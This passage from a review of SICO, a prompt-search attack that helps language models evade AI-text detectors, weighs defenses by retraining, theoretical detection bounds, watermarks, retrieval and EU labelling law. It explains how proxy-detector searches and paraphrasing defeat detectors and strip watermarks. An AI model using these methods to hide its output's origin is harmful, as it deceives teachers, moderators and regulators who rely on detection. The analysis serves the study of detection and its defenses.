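| Essays | SICO-Gen | 0.099 | 0.691 |
| Question answering | SICO-Para | 0.576 | 0.815 |
| Question answering | SICO-Gen | 0.489 | 0.784 |
| Reviews | SICO-Para | 0.264 | 0.782 |
| Reviews | SICO-Gen | 0.619 | 0.834 |

The AUC on plain AI text fell by at most 0.014. The new detector was also better at detecting SICO-Gen text, although its training data included SICO-Para text but no SICO-Gen text, so the two variants' outputs probably share some detectable features.

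These are large gains, but an AUC of 0.76 still means the pair ranks a human essay as more AI-like than a SICO essay about one time in four. Taking the higher score can also flag more human texts, because a text counts as flagged if either detector flags it. If each detector wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, the pair would flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. Lu and colleagues report only AUC for this defense, so the share of SICO text it would catch at a low false positive rate is unknown.

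### Training on more varied prompts

Park and colleagues got much better results without using any SICO text. They retrained the GPT-3.5 detector on answers to 2,000 new Eli5 questions. Each question had a human answer, an ordinary GPT-3.5 answer, and a GPT-3.5 answer written under four extra instructions that FAILOpt had found. Two of the instructions asked for humor, irony or sarcasm, one for a structured answer, and one for detailed examples and jargon. Retraining took less than an hour on two GPUs.

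The retrained detector had an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00 on SICO text across three tasks and both versions of GPT-3.5. Before retraining, its AUC ranged from 0.39 to 0.88. Retraining also improved its detection of plain AI text, without the trade-off Lu and colleagues had found. The detector did less well against DIPPER, the specially trained paraphraser. On Wikipedia text from the March model, its AUC was 0.85 both before and after retraining.

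Park and colleagues attribute the original weakness to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a clue that works in its training data but not elsewhere, as when an image classifier recognizes an object by its background. The GPT-3.5 detector was trained on a dataset in which ChatGPT answered each type of question under very few different prompts. ChatGPT tends to respond to such prompts in a formal, neutral tone, and a detector can score well by treating that tone as a sign of AI. But the tone depends on the prompt as much as on the model, so a user can change it by asking for a different one.

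To check this, they took four differences between human and ChatGPT answers described by the dataset's creators, and asked ChatGPT to rewrite its answers to reduce each one. GPT-4 judged which version better fitted the description of human writing. It chose the rewritten version 94% of the time for casualness and 77% for staying less strictly on topic, but under half the time for subjectivity and emotion. So at least two of the differences were easy to remove with a prompt. FAILOpt's searches also kept finding instructions to be casual or funny, and SICO's style descriptions often call for a similar style.

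Retraining with part of the data left out partly supports this explanation. When Park and colleagues used only human answers and ordinary GPT-3.5 answers, the detector still gave SICO's answers to questions an average 48% probability of being human with the March model and 90% with the June model. Including the varied prompts lowered these figures to 4% and 1%. On Wikipedia text, however, ordinary answers alone lowered the figure to about 1%, so something besides the variety of prompts must have helped there. Perhaps the new answers resembled the test texts more than the old training data did.

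Shortcut learning would also explain why SICO barely affected DetectGPT in this study, since DetectGPT isn't trained on labeled examples and so can't learn the quirks of one prompt. But it doesn't explain Lu and colleagues' results, in which DetectGPT's AUC fell below 0.5 on all three tasks with both variants of SICO.

### Whether hiding a detector protects it

Lu and colleagues describe detection as an arms race in which an attack works until defenders collect enough examples to train a new detector, and attackers then look for a way around that one. They argue that defenders have the advantage, mainly because defenders can restrict access to the detector and leave attackers with nothing to optimize against. They add that the defender is typically a large company with more money and computing power.

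Their own experiments count against the first point, because a prompt built with the GPT-3.5 detector fooled DetectGPT about as well as one built with DetectGPT itself. Hiding DetectGPT would therefore not have helped the defender.

The later tests support the argument more strongly. If text that evades one detector often fails to fool another, as with RADAR, an attacker who can't query the real target may not learn that the prompt has backfired. This protects a defender only if the hidden detector responds to different features from the public ones. RADAR is public, so an attacker could use it as the proxy. Zhou and colleagues used only the GPT-3.5 detector as their proxy, and their results don't show whether SICO could evade RADAR if the attacker could query it.

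Park and colleagues' results weaken the point about resources, because their retraining needed neither a large company's budget nor a collection of SICO texts. A defender might therefore be able to prepare for this kind of attack before seeing it.

However, both defenses were tested only against prompts that SICO had built against the old GPT-3.5 detector. An attacker could run SICO again with the improved detector as the proxy, and a new prompt cost Lu and colleagues only about a dollar in model fees. Restricting access to the detector should matter most here, because an attacker with access can respond to each retraining with another search. Testing this would require rebuilding the prompts twice, once with access to the retrained detector and once with access only to older public ones. Neither team reports doing so.

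Restricting access to a detector may not keep attackers out. The detector is useful only if teachers, editors or moderators can get results from it, and an attacker may be able to pose as one of them. Limiting the number of queries would hinder SICO, because it scores every candidate word separately. But restricting access also makes it harder for outsiders to measure how often the detector wrongly flags human writing.

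## What the results imply for telling where a text came from

SICO's results show that six particular detectors failed, but not whether they used the wrong features or whether human and AI writing had become too similar for any program to tell apart. Two theoretical results help answer this question.

### How well any detector could do

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on the best possible detector. It depends on the total variation distance (TV), a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Imagine that every possible text has one probability of coming from a human writer and another of coming from an AI. TV is half the sum, over all texts, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both sources. For any detector,

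AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At any threshold, the share of AI texts that a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Averaging this ceiling over all false positive rates, with the detection rate capped at 1, gives the formula. If TV is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68. A detector used to accuse people has to meet a stricter standard. Catching 90% of AI texts while flagging only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

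Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to get harder because better models should write more like people. As evidence, they estimated that text from larger versions of GPT-2 was closer to the web text that the models imitate. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only sequences of groups, which ignores most differences in wording. Their prediction is less certain than the theorem. Companies also train chatbots to answer in a particular style, which could make their writing less like most people's.

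Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but argue that it is too pessimistic when a detector has more than one text to judge. If the detector receives n independent texts from the same source, the TV between the distributions of human and AI collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, unless the human and AI distributions are identical. If the TV for single texts is δ, the number of texts needed for a given AUC grows with 1/δ², so halving δ roughly quadruples the number needed.

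Their example is a social media account that may be a bot. A moderator can collect many posts from such an account, whereas a teacher often has a single essay. A longer essay can help too, but Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that extra length doesn't necessarily reduce the error to zero. Schnell considers the two results compatible, because one is about what happens when the distributions move closer together and the other is about how much evidence can make up for it.

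Someone who uses SICO at scale may be easier to detect, because an account that posts hundreds of texts written with the same prompt gives a moderator hundreds of samples of the same style.

### What the bound implies about SICO's essays

The formula can also be turned around, so that a measured AUC gives a minimum for TV. On the essays that SICO-Para rewrote, Lu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.147 for Log-Rank, the detector that averages how predictable each word is. In about 85% of comparisons, then, the SICO essay looked more human than the human one. Reversing the scores would turn this into a detector with an AUC of 0.853. Putting that into the formula and solving for TV gives

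TV ≥ 1 − √(1 − 2 × (0.853 − 0.5)) ≈ 0.46

This calculation uses the paper's figures, but Lu and colleagues do not report the result themselves. With 200 texts of each kind, the standard error of this AUC is about 0.02, so the minimum could plausibly lie between 0.39 and 0.53.

SICO's essays were therefore still distinguishable from human ones. With a TV of 0.46, the best possible detector would misclassify 27% of an even mix of the two, and fewer if the true TV is higher. An error rate of 27% is much too high to justify an accusation. At a 1% false positive rate and a TV of 0.46, a detector could catch at most 47% of the SICO essays.

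Reversing Log-Rank would not give a teacher a useful tool, because it would miss ordinary AI text. Log-Rank's AUC on the unmodified AI essays was 0.914, and reversal would make it 0.086. Reversal could also lead to many false accusations. At the looser of the two thresholds Lu and colleagues tested, Log-Rank flagged 2% of SICO-Para essays and 28.5% of human ones. Flagging everything below that threshold instead would flag 98% of the SICO-Para essays and 71.5% of the human ones. A stricter cutoff would flag fewer human essays, but also fewer SICO-Para essays.

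SICO-Para seems to have overshot, since its rewritten essays scored as less predictable than most human ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that statistical detectors misjudge these rewrites because they don't have the prompt. The prompt includes the original text, which can make a word highly probable for the model even when a detector using only the rewrite gives it a low probability.

Park and colleagues' retrained detector supports the same conclusion. Its lowest AUC on SICO text was 0.96, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.72 between those texts and human writing. SICO exploited weaknesses in particular detectors, so its success is not evidence that AI writing had become indistinguishable from human writing.

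### Why studies of newer detectors disagree

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open one on 1,992 passages, including news, reviews and résumés. The AI passages came from four then-recent models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. On medium and long passages, one commercial detector, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text. It was the only detector that could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% and still detect AI text accurately. It also missed little AI text after StealthGPT, a commercial tool for evading detectors, had rewritten the passages. The other two commercial detectors, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, were vulnerable to such tools.

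Researchers at the University of Florida reached a much harsher conclusion in May 2026. FICS Research's *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (2026) reports that commercial detectors are unreliable and easy to circumvent. After a simple change to the language model, the detectors could no longer tell its text from human writing. Patrick Traynor, one of the researchers, said that universities and journals can't use these tools to decide cases that careers depend on.

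These findings are compatible because Jabarian and Imas tested a ready-made rewriting tool, while the Florida team changed how the model wrote the original text. A detector may have learned to recognize the output of popular rewriting tools and still fail on text produced in a new way. Shill and Nandi, whose study follows, note that rewriting systems built specifically for evasion still defeat detectors.

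The choice of measure can reverse a result. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) ran nine detectors on text that DIPPER, the specially trained paraphraser, had rewritten once. With each threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, all nine detectors caught fewer AI texts after the rewriting. Yet AUC rose for five of them, which on its own would suggest that the attack had failed. For Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while the share of AI texts caught fell from 74% to 68%. For a version of the GPT-3.5 detector, SICO's usual proxy, AUC rose from 0.724 to 0.814 while the share caught fell from 23% to 19%.

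Paraphrasing can raise a detector's AUC while making it catch fewer AI texts, as an invented example shows. Suppose the scores of human texts are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so that a cutoff of 99 flags 1% of them. Half of the AI texts score 99.5 and half score 50. The AUC is about 0.75, and the detector catches half of the AI texts. Paraphrasing then moves every AI text to 95. The AUC rises to 0.95, because each AI text now outranks 95% of the human ones, but the detector no longer catches any AI texts. Shill and Nandi found a milder version of this pattern with DIPPER, which left its own traces on the text and made the scores of AI texts more uniform.

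They also paraphrased the human texts, since people use rewriting tools on their own work. When they compared paraphrased AI text with paraphrased human text, none of the gains in AUC remained significant. For eight of the nine detectors, the model that wrote the text mattered more than any of the attacks, so two studies that use different models can easily get different results even without any attempt at evasion.

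A detector's error rate on one population and type of writing also may not hold for another. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. The average fell to 11.6% after ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, so using AI made the essays look more human to the detectors. Another team built detectors specifically for Graduate Record Examination essays, and these separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native speakers.

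Even professional editing can change an AI-text detector's score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 pairs of original and edited documents from an academic editing service. Some of the 13 detectors gave the edited versions lower AI scores, and others gave them higher scores. The scores from seven detectors shifted enough to matter in practice.

### When "AI-written" has no single meaning

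Some of the disagreement is about what a detector should detect. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) used four open models to make three AI versions of each of 1,800 human texts: a new text written by a model, the model's rewrite of that text, and its rewrite of the human original. The table gives the share that two detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
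|---|---|---|
| AI text written directly | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| AI text rewritten by the same model | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Human text rewritten by an AI | 30.8% | 15.1% |

Whether the bottom row shows a failure depends on the rule the detector is meant to enforce. If a teacher forbids any AI wording, Binoculars missed about 85% of the violations. But if the teacher only wants to know whether students developed their own arguments, the 15% of texts it flagged would be false accusations. Perrone and Romano distinguish the source of the content from the source of the wording, and one score can't measure both. They also caution that the gap between the two kinds of rewriting reflects both who wrote the original and how heavily the model changed it.

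In Lu and colleagues' experiments, AI wrote both the original text and SICO-Para's paraphrase of it. But the same prompt could paraphrase a person's own draft, and it might not be possible to tell from the words alone whether a person or a model wrote the original.

The ambiguity also makes it hard to measure false positives on recent writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of original texts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of the writers may have had help from an AI, so nobody knows how many of the flags were wrong. Pangram's figure therefore can't be compared directly with its near-zero error rate in Jabarian and Imas's study, which used verified human text.

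A teacher needs to know how likely a flagged essay is to be AI-generated, which depends on how common AI-generated essays are. In Schnell's example, a detector catches 95% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, it flags 95 of those and 495 human essays, so 16% of its flags are correct. If half the essays are AI-generated, 95% of its flags are correct.

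If students used SICO to generate their essays, a teacher could learn almost nothing from whether a detector flagged a text. In Lu and colleagues' tests, detectors with a false positive rate of about 5% were hardly more likely, on average, to flag a SICO-Para text than a human one.

### Watermarks and stored outputs

A watermark avoids part of this problem by making AI text measurably different, which raises TV. Lu and colleagues tested SICO-Para on text that a GPT-2 model generated with the green-list watermark. GPT-3.5 rewrote the text using a prompt that SICO had built with the GPT-3.5 detector.

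| Text | AUC of the watermark test | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified watermarked text | 0.998 | 99.0% |
| Rewritten by Parrot | 0.980 | 88.5% |
| Rewritten by DIPPER | 0.844 | 33.0% |
| Plain GPT-3.5 paraphrase | 0.753 | 18.0% |
| Rewritten by SICO-Para | 0.669 | 14.0% |

SICO-Para cut detection of watermarked text from 99% to 14%, but just asking GPT-3.5 to paraphrase cut it to 18%, so SICO's search added little. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that any method that rewrites the text heavily enough should remove the watermark. Each token determines the green list of favored tokens for the next one, so replacing a word disrupts both its own match with the list and the next word's. Sadasivan and colleagues cut detection of a similar watermark from 99.3% to 9.7% by paraphrasing repeatedly, without consulting any detector.

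A prompt alone should not remove a watermark, because the provider adds it as the model picks each token, so SICO-Gen text from a watermarked model should still carry it. SICO-Para succeeded because the rewriting model had no such watermark. If it had one, the rewritten text would carry that watermark instead of the original. This is why Sadasivan and colleagues argue that watermarks can prevent misuse only if all the major models have them.

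Watermarks can also lead to false accusations. Researchers queried a watermarked model a million times to estimate its green lists for 181 common words. Using those estimates, a person could write text that the detector attributed to the model.

Krishna and colleagues proposed retrieval instead, in which the company that runs a model stores everything the model writes. When someone submits a suspicious text, a program searches the database for a passage with a similar meaning and flags the text if it finds one. Paraphrasing is supposed to keep the meaning, so it is less effective at evading this method. Sadasivan and colleagues found that retrieval still caught almost all AI texts after one round of paraphrasing with DIPPER, but accuracy fell below about 60% after five.

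In principle, retrieval is well suited to detecting SICO's output. SICO-Para's text stays close in meaning to the original, which would be in the database if that company's model wrote it. SICO-Gen's answers would be in the database exactly as the model wrote them. Lu and colleagues did not test this.

Storing every conversation seriously compromises users' privacy, however, and only the company can search the database. A teacher would need the cooperation of every provider a student might have used, and a model running on the student's own computer would leave no record with any of them. Retrieval can also lead to false accusations. If a teacher asks the model to paraphrase a student's essay, the paraphrase enters the database, and the essay then matches it. Sadasivan and colleagues found that this produced a match every time. The same could happen to a student who asked a model to polish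 a draft.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable format so that it can be detected as AI-generated or manipulated. According to the European Commission, the marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The article doesn't prescribe a particular watermark, and the feasibility qualification matters for text because paraphrasing can easily remove a mark.

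The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026 for systems that came onto the market from that date. A July amendment to the Act gave providers of older systems until December 2, 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. On June 10, 2026, the European Commission published the final version of a voluntary code with practical steps for complying (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

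Short texts remain difficult to watermark. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts, with the threshold set at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The plain AI answers in Lu and colleagues' question-answering test averaged roughly 150 tokens, which is below that threshold.

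Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has begun to watermark the text of new models worldwide. According to IT-Online, it uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. SICO was tested on a different watermark, so the 14% detection rate from that test doesn't carry over, but some of the same limits apply. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that detection may fail if someone rewrites the text heavily, mixes it with other writing or submits too little of it. Anthropic gives only eligible organizations, such as regulators, educational institutions and independent researchers, access to its watermark detector.

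Anthropic also warns that text can carry the mark when Claude only proofread or translated what a person had written. A detected mark is evidence that Claude handled the text, but it doesn't show who supplied the ideas or whether the writer broke a rule. Schnell recommends judging those questions by evidence from the writing process, such as draft histories, supervised writing and questions the writer must answer in person. But writers can manipulate some of these records, and a nervous student may do badly in an oral exam on an essay that is entirely their own.
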